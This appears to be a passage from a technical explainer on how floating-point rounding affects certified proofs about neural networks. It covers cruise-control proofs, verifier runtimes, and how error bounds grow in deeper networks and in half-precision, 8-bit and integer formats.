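The main problem was in a control rule, not a network. An earlier cruise-control proof assumed that the car could always brake with exactly its maximum force. Any error in the braking command invalidated that proof, so the rule had to be changed and proved again.

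Control also requires less of the network than robustness does. Near the boundary between two actions, rounding may change which one the network selects. A margin test would reject such an input, but the control proof allows it if both actions are safe there.

The method is slow even for small networks. Daisy took between 1.5 and 2 hours for each network, and the cruise-control networks have only about 12,000 parameters. The proofs also relied on nnenum, which treats its own calculations as exact real arithmetic, so rounding inside the verifier could still invalidate them. The value of δ has to cover actuator errors as well as rounding, so imprecise brakes or motors leave less of it for rounding.

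### Where the error bounds become too large

Every certifier of this kind fails to certify inputs whose margin is below its error bound, even if the running network handles them correctly. This matters most to someone searching for the largest ε for which a network is robust.

Adding eight more layers like the second to the made-up network would raise its error bound for each score from about 0.003 to about 20. The real margin would probably not grow as much, because the bound assumes the worst stretching in every layer. Training can keep the stretching small, as it did for Murray's networks, but many networks are not trained this way.

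Half precision, a 16-bit format, has u = 2^−11, which raises γ₇₈₄ from 0.000047 to 0.62. The hidden neuron's error bound would rise from 0.00094 to about 12. For a sum of 3,072 terms, nu is 1.5, so the formula, which requires nu < 1, no longer applies. Neither Murray's certifier nor GPUPoly proved anything in half precision. One common 8-bit floating-point format has only four significant bits, so the formula fails from 16 terms onwards.

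Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits. The products are then exact, and the neuron rounds to 16 bits only once, at the end. For the same hidden neuron, this would reduce the bound from 12 to about 0.011. Murray leaves certificates for such hardware to future work, and they would depend on manufacturers documenting exactly how the hardware adds.

Networks that use 8-bit integers compute sums exactly, so γₙ is unnecessary. But rounding each neuron to one of 256 levels can cause an error of half a level, about 0.2% of the range. That is roughly 33,000 times the relative error of one single-precision operation, so the margin test must allow for much more error. Tools such as EQV avoid this extra allowance by modelling the rounding exactly.

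**Library functions.** A ReLU never rounds, but a sigmoid, tanh or softmax does, and the C99 standard does not limit their error. Murray expects rounding in an activation function to add one more term to the error bound. To compute that term, a certifier needs a guaranteed limit on the library's error over the whole range of inputs. CORE-MATH, which rounds correctly, would provide one, but the proof would then apply only to deployments that use CORE-MATH.
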